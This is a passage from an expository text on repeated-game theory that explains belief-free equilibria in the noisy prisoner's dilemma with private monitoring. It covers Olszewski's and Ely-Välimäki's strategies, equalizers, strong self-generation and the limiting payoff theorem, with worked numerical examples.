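For any x and y, this condition holds if δ and q are close enough to 1. Subtracting 1 from each of Olszewski's payoffs gives x = y = 1, and the condition becomes δ(2q − 1) ≥ 1/2 again.

In his game with δ = 0.9 and q = 0.95, r and s are both about 0.139. On the original scale, player 1's payoff is 1.944 when player 2 is in state C and 1.056 when she is in state D. The two-state strategy punishes less often than the one with a single period of memory, but for longer. When player 1 cooperates, player 2 switches to state D about once in 144 periods, and player 1 then has to cooperate for between seven and eight periods on average before she returns to state C. The two strategies still give the same payoff, 1.944, if both players begin by cooperating for certain.

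The probabilities r and s differ when x and y do. In another common version of the game, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. After rescaling, x = 1 and y = 1/2. With the same δ and q, a player should start punishing with probability 0.135 after a bad signal and stop with probability 0.067 after a good one. His opponent gains only half as much by defecting in state D as in state C, so a smaller reward keeps her indifferent in state D.

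Iwasaki and colleagues describe V_C as the highest payoff that any belief-free equilibrium gives in a single prisoner's dilemma of this kind. They then consider firms that compete in many markets, such as taxi companies in several areas. A firm could run a separate copy of the strategy in each market, which would leave its payoff per market unchanged. They show that by linking its markets, the firm can earn more than V_C per market if there are enough markets. In their strategy, a firm punishes by defecting in only some markets, and its probability of doing so is not proportional to the number of bad signals.

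### Reaching unequal payoffs

The two-state strategy can already give the players different payoffs. Each player's payoff depends only on the other's starting state. With the numbers above, the players can get any pair of payoffs between 1.056 and 1.944 by choosing their starting states, at random if necessary. As the noise vanishes, the set of these pairs expands to the square with corners (1, 1), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 2).

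The folk theorem also covers payoffs outside the square, up to (2.5, 1) and (1, 2.5). A player who cooperates in every period can never get more than 2. If player 1 gets more than 2, he cannot be indifferent between cooperating and defecting in every period, because always cooperating would then earn him the same payoff. The players must let him defect without consequences in some periods.

The obvious way to do this is to alternate. In even periods, player 1 defects freely and player 2 ignores her signal about him. In odd periods, he is accountable, meaning that player 2 keeps him indifferent. Player 2 is accountable in every period. If both players cooperate whenever they are accountable, each gets 2 in odd periods, while player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 0 in even periods. Patient players therefore average close to 2.5 and 1, respectively.

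Player 1 must deter player 2 from defecting in every period, but he can punish her only in odd ones, since he defects in even periods anyway. In each odd period he has two signals to respond to. One reports what she did in the previous period, and by the earlier calculation it must raise his probability of defecting by β when it is bad. The other reports what she did two periods earlier. The punishment for it arrives a period later, so the required increase is

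γ = 1/(2δ²(2q − 1)).

If both signals are bad, he should defect with probability β + γ. With δ = 0.9 and q = 0.95, this is 0.617 + 0.686 = 1.303, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. Greater patience and better signals reduce the sum, but it stays above 1 whenever δ or q is below 1. This is because player 2 can gain 1 from defecting in each of two periods, for a total of 2, and player 1 can take at most 2 from her in the one odd period. That punishment is just large enough with perfect signals and no discounting, but any noise or discounting makes it too small.

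Olszewski fixes this by giving player 1 slightly fewer free periods. In a cycle of 2m + 1 periods, he defects freely in m of them and is accountable in the other m + 1. Player 2's temptations now add up to 2m + 1 per cycle, and player 1 can take up to 2(m + 1) from her, leaving a margin of 1. For any given m, this margin covers noise and discounting if q and δ are close enough to 1.

The shortest such cycle has three periods and works at δ = 0.9 and q = 0.95. Player 1 always defects in the first period. In the other two, bad signals about player 2 raise player 1's probability of defecting as follows.

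| Bad signal about player 2's action in | Increase in the second period | Increase in the third period |
|---|---|---|
| First period of this cycle | 0.617 | – |
| Second period of this cycle | – | 0.617 |
| Third period of the previous cycle | 0.383 | 0.337 |

If all the relevant signals are bad, player 1 defects with probability 1 in the second period and 0.954 in the third. The bad signal from the previous cycle caused the trouble under simple alternation, but he can now spread his response to it over two periods. Player 2 always cooperates in the first period of the cycle. She defects with probability 0.686 in the second period if her signal from the third period of the previous cycle was bad, and with probability 0.617 in the third if her signal from the second was bad. Olszewski's schedule uses longer delays and therefore requires more patient players, but it balances gains and losses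 in the same way.

If the players play the first cycle as if they had already been cooperating, player 1 gets about 2.33 and player 2 about 1.20. For very patient players with almost no noise, the three-period cycle gives payoffs near 2.33 and 1.33. Longer cycles bring player 1's share of free periods closer to one half. With m = 5 the limiting payoffs are about 2.45 and 1.09, and with m = 20 they are about 2.49 and 1.02. Longer cycles also require more patience and accuracy, so the payoffs approach (2.5, 1) without reaching it.

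Exchanging the players' roles gives payoffs near (1, 2.5), and permanent defection gives (1, 1). Together with near-full cooperation, this covers all four corners of the region in the folk theorem. A public random draw before the game can select one of the four equilibria, and the players can approximate every payoff pair in between by adjusting the odds.

Bhaskar and Obara's method for obtaining asymmetric payoffs requires positively correlated errors in some prisoner's dilemmas. Ely and Välimäki's theorem covers those games without any condition on the correlation.

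### Equalizer strategies

Olszewski's strategy fixes the opponent's payoff, since every plan earns the opponent the same amount. Evolutionary biologists had already found strategies with this property for games without noise. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) called them equalizers in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*. They considered players who observe each other perfectly and care about their undiscounted long-run average payoff. They proved that in a prisoner's dilemma, a player who remembers only the last round can hold every opponent to the same average payoff π, for any π between the payoffs of mutual defection and mutual cooperation.

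Their formula amounts to a simple rule. Let u be the opponent's payoff in the last round. The player next cooperates with probability

1 − a(u − π) if he has just cooperated, and

−a(u − π) if he has just defected,

where a is a positive number small enough to keep all the probabilities between 0 and 1. Each point that the opponent expects above π in one round thus lowers the player's probability of cooperating in the next by a. That probability can never fall by more than 1 in total, so the opponent's gains above π can never add up to more than 1/a. Spread over an endless game, they average out to zero. The same reasoning applies to losses.

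With perfect signals and no discounting, β = 1/2 in Olszewski's game with π = 2 and a = 1/2. His strategy is then to cooperate if the opponent has just cooperated and to defect with probability 1/2 if she has just defected.

William Press and Freeman Dyson drew wide attention to such strategies in 2012. They showed that a player can impose a linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the opponent does. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (2025) restates this result. Equalizers are the case in which the relation does not include the player's own payoff. In other cases, the player can secure a gain over the mutual-defection payoff that is a fixed multiple of the opponent's gain, which Press and Dyson called extortion.

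Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund (2015), in *Partners or rivals?*, extended the theory to players who discount the future. By their equations, Olszewski's strategy with perfect signals is an equalizer that sets the opponent's payoff at 2. His strategy also satisfies the corresponding equations for noisy private signals in *Conditions for the existence of zero-determinant strategies under observation errors* (2021).

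Hilbe and colleagues nevertheless study a different question, which is how much one player can control without knowing what the other wants. The threats in a standard folk theorem influence only an opponent who tries to maximise his payoff, whereas an equalizer has the same effect on any opponent. But a player who uses an equalizer cannot fix his own payoff, which can be low. With δ = 0.9 and q = 0.95, Olszewski's strategy gives a permanent defector 1.938 and its user about 0.53, less than the 1 he could secure by always defecting.

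Ely and Välimäki need both players' strategies to form an equilibrium. Boerlijst and colleagues observed that two equalizers form one, since neither player can gain by changing his strategy. They added that neither player would lose by changing, and that if both changed, they would probably no longer be in equilibrium.

Equalizers are also too limited for a full folk theorem. In Olszewski's game, an opponent who always cooperates gets at most 2, so no strategy can guarantee every opponent more than that. The cycles can give player 1 up to 2.5 because player 2 keeps him indifferent only in the periods when he is accountable and leaves him strictly better off defecting in the others.

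## 2005: the definition of belief-free equilibrium and its recursive structure

The two-state strategy and the three-period cycle look different, but a player facing either can ignore what his opponent has seen. Ely and colleagues made this property a definition in their 2005 article in *Econometrica*. The definition let them study all such equilibria together, whereas earlier work had constructed them one at a time.

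### The definition

Let s₁ and s₂ be the players' strategies, and let h₁ and h₂ be private histories of the same length. Write s₁|h₁ for player 1's continuation strategy, which is what s₁ prescribes from h₁ onward. Let B₁(h₂) be the set of player 1's best replies to s₂|h₂. These are the plans he would choose from if he knew everything player 2 had done and seen. The pair (s₁, s₂) is belief-free if, for every pair of histories h₁ and h₂,

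s₁|h₁ is in B₁(h₂), and s₂|h₂ is in B₂(h₁).

Sequential equilibrium requires only that player 1's plan be best on average, given how likely he thinks each of player 2's histories is, so the plan may do badly against some of them. Sekiguchi's mixture of grim trigger and permanent defection, for example, is not belief-free, because a player who has chosen grim trigger would drop it if he learned that his opponent was defecting forever.

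Every belief-free profile is a sequential equilibrium, however, and the proof is short. Suppose player 1 has seen h₁ and assigns probability μ(h₂) to each history h₂ that player 2 may have. If U₁(z, s₂|h₂) is his payoff from a plan z when her history is h₂, he expects

Σ μ(h₂) U₁(z, s₂|h₂).

In a belief-free profile, the plan s₁|h₁ maximises U₁(z, s₂|h₂) over z for each h₂ separately. It therefore maximises the average of these payoffs under any probabilities μ(h₂), including those given by Bayes' rule. The converse fails because a plan can maximise the average under the Bayes' rule probabilities without maximising every term in it.

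Some belief-free equilibria are trivial. If the players repeat a stage-game equilibrium whatever happens, knowing the past does not help either player predict what the other will do. Permanent defection in the prisoner's dilemma is therefore belief-free. Since every finite stage game has an equilibrium, possibly a mixed one, every repeated game of this kind has a belief-free equilibrium.

Perfect public equilibria under public monitoring are also belief-free. In these equilibria, the opponent's future behaviour depends only on signals that both players have seen, so a player would gain nothing from seeing the opponent's private records. The definition becomes restrictive when monitoring is private and players respond to what they alone have seen.

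Belief-free equilibrium is similar to ex post equilibrium in mechanism design, the theory of designing rules for auctions and other institutions. In an ex post equilibrium, each participant's action would still be optimal if he learned the others' private information. Belief-free equilibrium applies this requirement to the players' private histories in every period.

### What a player can ignore

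A player in a belief-free equilibrium would have no reason to change his plan if he learned the opponent's private history. He also does not need to know what the opponent thinks he has seen. He is willing to do what the strategy prescribes whether he treats every bad signal as an error or as proof of cheating, even if that inference is mistaken.

Player 1 can also ignore any correlation between the two players' signals. Player 2's future behaviour depends on her own signals, so he needs to know only how his actions affect the probabilities of those signals.

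At δ = 0.6 and q = 0.95, plain grim trigger can be an equilibrium if errors are correlated, but not if they are independent. Olszewski's strategy is an equilibrium in both cases, with the same punishment probability of 0.926.

Kandori (2008), in *Weakly Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, relaxed the definition slightly. A player's plan must still be optimal if he learns everything in the others' histories except the signals they received in the latest period. He has to estimate those signals from his own action and signal, so the correlation between players' signals matters again. Under this weaker definition, Kandori constructed an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma that is more efficient than the belief-free ones and in which each player strictly prefers the action he is supposed to take.

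### What a player still has to know

"Belief-free" refers only to beliefs about private histories. Each player must still expect the other to follow the equilibrium strategy. The strategies also depend on the payoffs, the discount factor and the accuracy of the signals.

In Olszewski's game with δ = 0.9 and q = 0.95, a player responds to a bad signal by defecting with probability 0.617, which makes the expected loss from a defection equal to the gain of 1. The table shows what happens if the players keep using 0.617 when one of the values used to calculate it is slightly different.

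| What is different | Gain from defecting | Expected cost of defecting | What a player prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | Indifferent |
| δ is 0.91 | 1 | 1.011 | Always cooperate |
| δ is 0.89 | 1 | 0.989 | Always defect |
| q is 0.94 | 1 | 0.978 | Always defect |
| Defecting gains 1.01 | 1.01 | 1 | Always defect |

Even the case in the second row undermines cooperation, because a player who strictly prefers to cooperate will no longer punish bad signals, and then his opponent has no reason to cooperate. If the players know the new numbers, they can restore the equilibrium by adjusting the probability of punishment, but no single probability works for a range of values.

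In *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) studied what remains possible when players know they are patient but do not know the exact discount factor. Hörner, who helped define belief-free equilibrium, is a co-author. They require a strategy profile to be optimal for all sufficiently high discount factors at once. Grim trigger meets this requirement under perfect monitoring, since in the game used here it is an equilibrium at every δ from 1/2 upwards. With conditionally independent private signals, permanent defection is the only outcome in the prisoner's dilemma that meets it.

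The proof builds on Matsushima's argument, which implies that any other equilibrium must make a player indifferent at some point. But an action that brings a gain today and a loss tomorrow can leave him indifferent at one discount factor and not at nearby ones. Cavounidis and colleagues' result therefore covers Sekiguchi's belief-based equilibrium as well as the belief-free ones.

Signal accuracy poses a similar problem, since players who cannot see each other's actions have difficulty learning how often their signals are wrong. Compte and Postlewaite, in *Belief free equilibria*, criticise belief-free equilibrium for depending on the assumed monitoring structure. Barton (2026), in *(Ab)using Indifference*, proves that when signals are conditionally independent, even a little private information about preferences rules out every non-trivial belief-free equilibrium.

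### Regimes

In a belief-free equilibrium, a player's optimal actions in a given period do not depend on what has happened before. Ely and colleagues call the players' sets of optimal actions the regime for that period. More exactly, an action is in player 1's set if some plan that starts with it is a best reply to player 2's continuation strategy, whatever player 2's history, and remains a best reply in later periods.

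The prisoner's dilemma has nine possible regimes, because each player's set can be {C}, {D} or {C, D}. The equilibria described so far use three of them.

| Equilibrium | Player 1's optimal actions | Player 2's optimal actions |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent defection | D | D |
| Olszewski's strategy with one period of memory | C and D | C and D |
| Ely and Välimäki's two-state strategy | C and D | C and D |
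| Three-period cycle, first period | D | C and D |
| Three-period cycle, other periods | C and D | C and D |

A regime can include actions that nobody takes. In the first period of the cycle, for example, player 2 always cooperates, but defecting would be just as good for her because player 1's later response would cancel the gain.

Regimes also show why indifference is unavoidable in these equilibria. Suppose player 2 cooperates after one private history and defects after another. Each action must be part of a best reply whatever player 1 has seen. Player 2's own history affects neither her future payoffs nor player 1's behaviour, so either action would be optimal after either history. A player in a belief-free equilibrium can therefore respond to private information only when she is indifferent between the responses.

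### Combining strategies from different equilibria

If two belief-free equilibria have the same regime in every period, player 1's strategy from one and player 2's strategy from the other also form a belief-free equilibrium. Ely and colleagues call this exchangeability and compare it to the same property in two-person zero-sum games.

To prove it, they show that any strategy that always chooses from the regime is a best reply. Suppose player 2 starts from her equilibrium strategy and changes only her first-period action, to another action in the regime. By definition, some optimal plan begins with that action. Her original continuation strategy is optimal from the next period on, whatever player 1 has seen, so she can return to it without loss. She can then change her action in the second period in the same way, then in the third, and so on, without lowering her payoff. After T such changes,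 the first T periods of her strategy can match those of any plan that stays within the regimes. Discounting makes the remaining periods negligible when T is large.

The one-period-memory strategy and the two-state strategy have the same regimes, so one player can use the first while the other uses the second. If player 1 uses the one-period-memory strategy and player 2 starts the two-state strategy in the cooperative state, player 1 gets 1.944 and player 2 gets 1.938, again with δ = 0.9 and q = 0.95. If player 2 starts in the defecting state instead, player 1's payoff falls to 1.056, while player 2's remains 1.938.

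This works only if the two equilibria have the same regime. In the battle of the sexes, two people want to meet but prefer different places. Always meeting at his favourite place is a belief-free equilibrium, and so is always meeting at hers. These equilibria have different regimes, and if the couple took one strategy from each, they would never meet.

As a result, the possible payoffs for a given sequence of regimes form a rectangle. Player 1's payoff depends only on player 2's strategy, since all of player 1's strategies that stay within the regimes are best replies to it. Player 2's payoff likewise depends only on player 1's strategy. If one equilibrium gives (v₁, v₂) and another with the same regimes gives (v₁′, v₂′), then (v₁, v₂′) and (v₁′, v₂) are also equilibrium payoffs. This is why the two-state strategy reached a square of payoffs, and why payoffs near (2.5, 1) required a different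 sequence of regimes.

The rectangular structure is specific to two-player games. With three players, player 2's strategy affects the payoffs of both player 1 and player 3, so those two players' payoffs no longer vary separately and are much harder to calculate.

### The opponent's history as the state

In a belief-free equilibrium, player 1's continuation payoff depends only on player 2's history. Suppose instead that, for the same history h₂ of player 2, player 1 expected a higher payoff after his own history h₁ than after h₁′. After h₁′ he could then play as if he had seen h₁, and he would get the higher payoff because player 2's behaviour depends only on h₂. His prescribed plan after h₁′ would therefore not be a best reply, which contradicts the definition.

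This makes it possible to use recursive methods again. Under public monitoring, both players know the public history, which determines both of their continuation payoffs. In a belief-free equilibrium, each player's continuation payoff depends only on the other player's private history.

### Strong self-generation

Ely and colleagues used this separation to adapt the method of Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, in which current play and promised future payoffs together generate today's payoff. Begin with a single regime that applies in every period, with A₁ and A₂ as the players' sets of optimal actions. Let W₁ be a set of possible payoffs for player 1. A payoff v₁ is generated by W₁ if there are

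- a mixed action α₂ for player 2 that uses only actions in A₂, and
- a continuation payoff w₁(a₂, σ₂) for player 1, for each action a₂ that player 2 may take and each signal σ₂ that she may see, lying in W₁ or between two of its members,

such that every action a₁ satisfies

v₁ ≥ (1 − δ)u₁(a₁, α₂) + δ Σ α₂(a₂) m₂(σ₂ | a₁, a₂) w₁(a₂, σ₂),

with equality if a₁ is in A₁. Here u₁ is player 1's stage-game payoff, m₂ is the probability that player 2 sees the signal σ₂, and the sum runs over her actions and signals.

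The right-hand side is player 1's total payoff from taking a₁ today. He gets exactly v₁ from any action in the regime and at most v₁ from any other. The original method required only that players not gain by deviating. This version is "strong" because it also requires them to be indifferent among all the actions in the regime.

The inequality contains neither player 1's own signal nor the joint distribution of the two signals, so correlation between the signals is irrelevant.

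The same condition, with the roles reversed, applies to player 2 and a set W₂. The rectangle W₁ × W₂ is strongly self-generating if each set generates all its own members. Ely and colleagues proved that every payoff pair in such a rectangle is a belief-free equilibrium payoff, and that the set of all belief-free equilibrium payoffs for the regime is strongly self-generating.

To construct the strategies, player 2 keeps track of a number, the payoff she currently owes player 1. Each period she does the following:

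1. She finds the mixed action and the continuation payoffs that generate this number, and draws her action.
2. She looks up the continuation payoff for the action she has taken and the signal she has received.
3. If that payoff belongs to W₁, it becomes the new number. If it lies between two members of W₁, she chooses one of them at random, with probabilities that give the right average.

Player 1 does the same for player 2. Neither player can get more than his promised payoff, and each gets it as long as he chooses actions from the regime, so both are willing to follow the procedure.

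Keeping the payoffs separate makes punishment inefficient. When player 2 punishes player 1 after a false alarm, player 1 loses future payoff but player 2 gains nothing, because her payoff depends on his record. With informative public signals, the players can often avoid this waste by transferring future payoff from one to the other. Kandori attributes the greater efficiency of his weakly belief-free equilibrium to the fact that it partly restores such transfers.

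### A worked example with two values

Olszewski's strategy is a simple case of this method. With δ = 0.9 and q = 0.95, player 2's continuation strategy is worth 1.944 to player 1 if player 2 has just seen a good signal and 1.821 if player 2 has just seen a bad one. The table breaks down player 1's total in each case.

| Player 2's latest signal | Player 1's action | 0.1 × today's expected payoff | 0.9 × expected future payoff | Total |
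|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | C | 0.200 | 1.744 | 1.944 |
| Good | D | 0.300 | 1.644 | 1.944 |
| Bad | C | 0.077 | 1.744 | 1.821 |
| Bad | D | 0.177 | 1.644 | 1.821 |

Defecting raises player 1's payoff today by 1, or by 0.1 in the discounted average. It also raises the probability that player 2 sees a bad signal by 0.9, and a bad signal lowers player 1's continuation value by 0.123, the difference between the two values. After discounting, the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.123 = 0.1, the same as the gain. The set containing 1.944 and 1.821 therefore generates both of its members.

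### Finding all the payoffs

To find the largest strongly self-generating set, one starts with all feasible payoffs for each player and repeatedly discards those that the remaining ones cannot generate. Ely and colleagues proved that the payoffs that are never discarded form the largest such set. For each player, this set is a closed interval if it is not empty.

In Olszewski's game, player 1's feasible payoffs run from 0 to 3. Keep δ = 0.9 and q = 0.95 and let both players be indifferent in every period. To make player 1 indifferent, his continuation payoff must be 0.123 higher after a good signal than after a bad one. Player 2 gives him the highest possible payoff by cooperating now and promising the top of the current interval after a good signal. If the top is H, the new top is

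0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (H − 0.05 × 0.123) = 0.9H + 0.194.

She gives him the lowest possible payoff by defecting and promising the bottom of the interval, L, after a bad signal. The new bottom is

0.9 × (L + 0.95 × 0.123) = 0.9L + 0.106.

| Steps | Lowest payoff | Highest payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.106 | 2.894 |
| 2 | 0.201 | 2.799 |
| 10 | 0.688 | 2.312 |
| 20 | 0.927 | 2.073 |
| 50 | 1.050 | 1.950 |
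| Limit | 1.056 | 1.944 |

After ten steps, the interval contains the payoffs that player 2 could deliver if she had to keep player 1 indifferent for ten periods and could promise him any feasible payoff after that. As the number of steps grows, unrealistic promises about the distant future matter less, and the endpoints of the interval converge to the values of the two states in Ely and Välimäki's strategy.

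The calculation also shows when no such equilibrium exists. If q is only 0.7, the two continuation payoffs must differ by 0.278 to keep player 1 indifferent. After 15 steps, the interval has shrunk to a width of 0.221. No two payoffs in it are far enough apart, so the next step leaves the empty set.

### Why two states are enough

Ely and colleagues' recipe could require player 2 to keep track of many different numbers. They proved, however, that she never needs more than two. If player 1's possible payoffs form the interval from L to H, player 2 can use one state worth L to him and another worth H. Whenever she owes him some payoff w in between, she moves to the better state with probability

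(w − L)/(H − L)

and to the worse one otherwise. On average, he receives exactly w.

For the interval from 1.056 to 1.944, this gives the two-state strategy of the previous section. When player 2 is in the cooperative state and sees a bad signal, she must give player 1 a continuation payoff of 1.821. She therefore stays in that state with probability (1.821 − 1.056)/(1.944 − 1.056), about 0.861, and moves to the defecting state with probability 0.139. To give player 1 a payoff of 1.5 from the start, she chooses her first state by tossing a fair coin.

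The result is a version of the bang-bang principle, under which extreme continuation payoffs are enough. It limits how complicated the equilibrium strategies have to be, but a player may still deviate to any strategy.

It also makes a proposed equilibrium easy to check. Iwasaki and colleagues point out that when both players use two-state machines, comparing four situations is enough, one for each combination of states. Whichever state player 2 is in, player 1 must get the same payoff from the plans that start in his two states, and no other plan may give him more.

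When each state prescribes a definite action, a player would not want to change his strategy even if he learned the opponent's next move before choosing his own. Ely and colleagues note that this property is stronger than the definition requires, since knowing an opponent's private history does not reveal the outcome of a random choice she is about to make.

### Public randomisation

The method so far assumes the same regime in every period, but regimes alternate in the cycles that give one player a payoff above 2. The set of possible payoffs then changes from period to period, and the continuation game is no longer the same as the original game.

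Ely and colleagues solve this by using a public random draw to select the regime at the start of each period. The probabilities p are the same in every period and the draw is independent of everything that has happened, so every period looks the same before the draw. Because the draw contains no information about anyone's conduct, the players still have only their private signals as evidence about each other.

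The definition of strong self-generation changes only slightly. For each regime A, there must be a payoff v₁(A) that satisfies the earlier inequality for that regime, with all continuation payoffs taken from the same set W₁ or from between its members. Player 1's payoff before the draw is the average

v₁ = Σ p(A) v₁(A).

Combining regimes can support incentives that one regime alone could not. Suppose player 1 is free to defect in every period while player 2 is supposed to be indifferent between her actions. He always defects, so he cannot punish her, and she strictly prefers to defect too. If the draw sometimes selects a regime in which he is accountable as well, he can punish her in those periods for earlier defections.

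Players who are patient enough do not need the public draw. An online appendix, *Dispensability of the randomization device in "Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games"* (Ely, Hörner and Olszewski, 2004), replaces the draw with a fixed cycle in which each regime appears about as often as the draw would have selected it. Both players know their position in the cycle and adjust the range of payoffs they can promise accordingly.

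Replacing the public draw with a cycle requires patience because an impatient player cares where in the cycle he is. In the three-period cycle, player 1 is free to defect in one period out of three. At δ = 0.9, that regime has a discounted weight of 0.37 when it comes first, 0.33 when it comes second and 0.30 when it comes last. As δ approaches 1, all three weights approach one third, so the players' prospects in every period are nearly the same as under a draw that selects that regime with probability 1/3. The appendix shows that, apart from degenerate cases, sufficiently patient players can reach every payoff pair in the interior of the limiting set without the public draw.

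## 2005: which payoffs belief-free equilibria can reach

Strong self-generation gives the belief-free payoffs for one discount factor and one regime distribution at a time. For patient players, Ely and colleagues showed that it is enough to solve two small optimisation problems per player in each regime and average the results over regimes. Using this method, they found that the folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma does not carry over to most other games.

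### Fines and bonuses

In Olszewski's prisoner's dilemma, in the regime where both actions are optimal for both players, player 1's possible payoffs form an interval from L to H. When player 2 must give him H, she cannot promise him more than H from the next period on, so she can punish him by lowering his future payoff but cannot reward him by raising it. When she must give him L, she can reward him but not punish him.

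A fine also must not push player 1's continuation payoff below L, but patient players can ignore this limit because a fine worth f in a single period's payoff lowers his average payoff from tomorrow on by only (1 − δ)f/δ. At q = 0.95, the fine in this game is 1.111. It lowers his continuation payoff by 0.123 at δ = 0.9 and by 0.011 at δ = 0.99, compared with an interval 0.889 wide.

Without the limit, the discount factor drops out of the problem. Let A be a regime with optimal sets A₁ and A₂. Define H₁(A) as the highest v₁ for which player 2 has a mixed action α₂, using only actions in A₂, and fines f(a₂, σ₂) ≥ 0 such that every action a₁ satisfies

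v₁ ≥ u₁(a₁, α₂) − Σ α₂(a₂) m₂(σ₂ | a₁, a₂) f(a₂, σ₂),

with equality if a₁ is in A₁. Define L₁(A) as the lowest v₁ that satisfies the same condition with bonuses added in place of the fines. Both become linear programs if one treats each fine or bonus, multiplied by the probability of the action it follows, as a single unknown.

In the prisoner's dilemma they take a line each. To give player 1 as much as possible, player 2 cooperates and fines him f after a bad signal. He is indifferent between cooperating and defecting if

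2 − (1 − q)f = 3 − qf, so f = 1/(2q − 1),

and his payoff is

H₁ = 2 − (1 − q)/(2q − 1).

To give him as little as possible, she defects and pays him a bonus b after a good signal. He is indifferent if

qb = 1 + (1 − q)b, so b = 1/(2q − 1),

and his payoff is

L₁ = 1 + (1 − q)/(2q − 1).

At q = 0.95 these are 1.944 and 1.056, the values that the repeated discarding of payoffs approached after more than fifty steps.

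Player 1 loses (1 − q)/(2q − 1), here 0.056, to undeserved fines. Kandori uses a general lower bound on such losses, which Dilip Abreu, Paul Milgrom and David Pearce found in 1991. The bound is the gain from defecting divided by ℓ − 1, where ℓ is the likelihood ratio of the most incriminating signal, meaning how many times more likely that signal is after a defection than after cooperation. In Olszewski's game ℓ is 0.95/0.05 = 19, so the bound is 1/18, which is also 0.056.

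### The payoff theorem

Suppose that regime A occurs with probability p(A). Averaging the bounds gives

L₁(p) = Σ p(A) L₁(A) and H₁(p) = Σ p(A) H₁(A),

and likewise for player 2. If neither player's lower bound exceeds his upper bound, p defines a rectangle of payoff pairs, with player 1 anywhere from L₁(p) to H₁(p) and player 2 anywhere from L₂(p) to H₂(p). Ely and colleagues proved that, as δ approaches 1, the set of belief-free equilibrium payoffs approaches the union of these rectangles over all such p, provided that at least one p gives both players an interval of positive width.

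No belief-free equilibrium can do better than this. In a period with regime A, player 1 gets at most (1 − δ)H₁(A) plus δ times the highest payoff available to him from the next period on. Applying this to one period after another bounds his total by

(1 − δ)[H₁(A¹) + δH₁(A²) + δ²H₁(A³) + …],

where Aᵗ is the regime in period t. The weights 1 − δ, (1 − δ)δ and so on add up to 1, so if p(A) is the total weight of the periods with regime A, the bound is H₁(p). The argument for the lower bound is the same. It works for any sequence of regimes, so the players gain nothing by choosing regimes in a more complicated way than by independent draws from a fixed distribution.

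Conversely, patient players can reach every point in the interior of a rectangle whose sides both have positive length. Player 2 multiplies the fines and bonuses from the linear programs by (1 − δ)/δ to turn them into changes in continuation payoffs. For δ close enough to 1, these changes fit inside player 1's interval, and the rectangle is strongly self-generating.

The theorem also gives the best lopsided payoff at a given accuracy. The cycles in Olszewski's construction could approach that payoff only as the noise vanished. The table shows the bounds for two regimes at q = 0.95.

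| Optimal actions | L₁ | H₁ | L₂ | H₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both players: C and D | 1.056 | 1.944 | 1.056 | 1.944 |
| Player 1: D; player 2: C and D | 1 | 3 | 1.056 | −0.056 |

In the second regime player 1 defects freely. Player 2 must be willing to cooperate against him, which pays her 0 before any fines, yet no bonus scheme that keeps her willing can hold her below 1.056. Her bounds are the wrong way round, so the players cannot use this regime in every period. They can use it in a fraction w of periods if her average interval still has a width of at least zero:

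0.889(1 − w) − 1.111w ≥ 0, or w ≤ 0.444.

With w = 0.444, player 1 gets up to 0.556 × 1.944 + 0.444 × 3 = 2.414, and player 2 gets 1.056. As the noise vanishes, w rises to one half and the payoffs approach (2.5, 1).

Two regimes that each fail alone can work in combination. If the players take turns at defecting freely, each has a width of 2 in his own free periods and −1.111 in the others, which averages to 0.444. The belief-free set can therefore be larger than the set found by solving each constant regime separately and averaging the resulting equilibria.

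With cruder signals, undeserved punishments lower payoffs more. In Kandori's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3/2 and his opponent −1/6. A player sees a bad signal one third of the time when both cooperate and five eighths of the time when only his opponent defects, so ℓ is 15/8. A player who must be willing to cooperate then gets at most 1 − 0.5/(ℓ − 1) = 3/7, even if his opponent always cooperates. Kandori shows that the two players' belief-free payoffs total at most 8/7 at any discount factor, compared with 2 for mutual cooperation. In his weakly belief-free equilibrium, where one player's punishment is partly the other's gain, they get about 1.27 in total at δ = 0.99.

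### Positive, negative and abnormal games

Player 1's width in regime A is the difference H₁(A) − L₁(A). It measures how far player 2 can vary player 1's future payoff while respecting the regime, and it may be negative. Games fall into three classes according to the average widths that their regimes can produce.

In the positive case, some p gives both players a positive width, and the set of payoffs is the union of rectangles.

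In the negative case, every p that gives one player a positive width gives the other a negative one. Neither player's continuation payoff can then depend on what the other has seen. Without future rewards or punishments, the players must play a stage-game equilibrium in every period, so the belief-free payoffs are the averages of stage-game equilibrium payoffs.

In the abnormal case, which lies between these two, some p gives one player a positive width and the other a width of exactly zero, but no p gives both a positive width. Ely and colleagues show that this can happen only if a player has a dominant action that pays him the same whatever the opponent does. An extreme example is a player whose payoff never changes. He is always willing to reward or punish his opponent, who has no way to reward or punish him. In an abnormal game, the payoff of the player with the dominant action is fixed,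 and only the opponent's can vary. Almost any small change in the payoffs takes a game out of this class.

Adding the two players' widths in each regime is a quick way to identify many negative games. If the sum is zero or less in every regime, it is also zero or less on average, so one player's average width can be positive only if the other's is negative. Ely and colleagues give a general test. A game is positive exactly when, for every pair of non-negative weights that are not both zero, the weighted sum of the widths is positive in at least one regime.

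A game's class depends on its signals as well as its payoffs. In Olszewski's game, the loss r is (1 − q)/(2q − 1). The widths add up to 2 − 4r when both players are indifferent, to 1 − 2r when one of them defects freely and the other is indifferent against an opponent who never cooperates, and to zero or less in every other regime. When q is at most 0.75, r is at least 1/2 and none of these sums is positive, so the game is negative and permanent defection is the only belief-free outcome. The 75 per cent threshold that limited the strategy with one period of memory therefore limits every belief-free equilibrium of this game, however patient the players are.

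### Vanishing noise

As the signals become almost perfect, undeserved fines and bonuses disappear and the linear programs reduce to two formulas:

H₁(A) = the maximum over α₂ of the minimum over a₁ in A₁ of u₁(a₁, α₂),

L₁(A) = the minimum over α₂ of the maximum over all a₁ of u₁(a₁, α₂),

where α₂ uses only actions in A₂.

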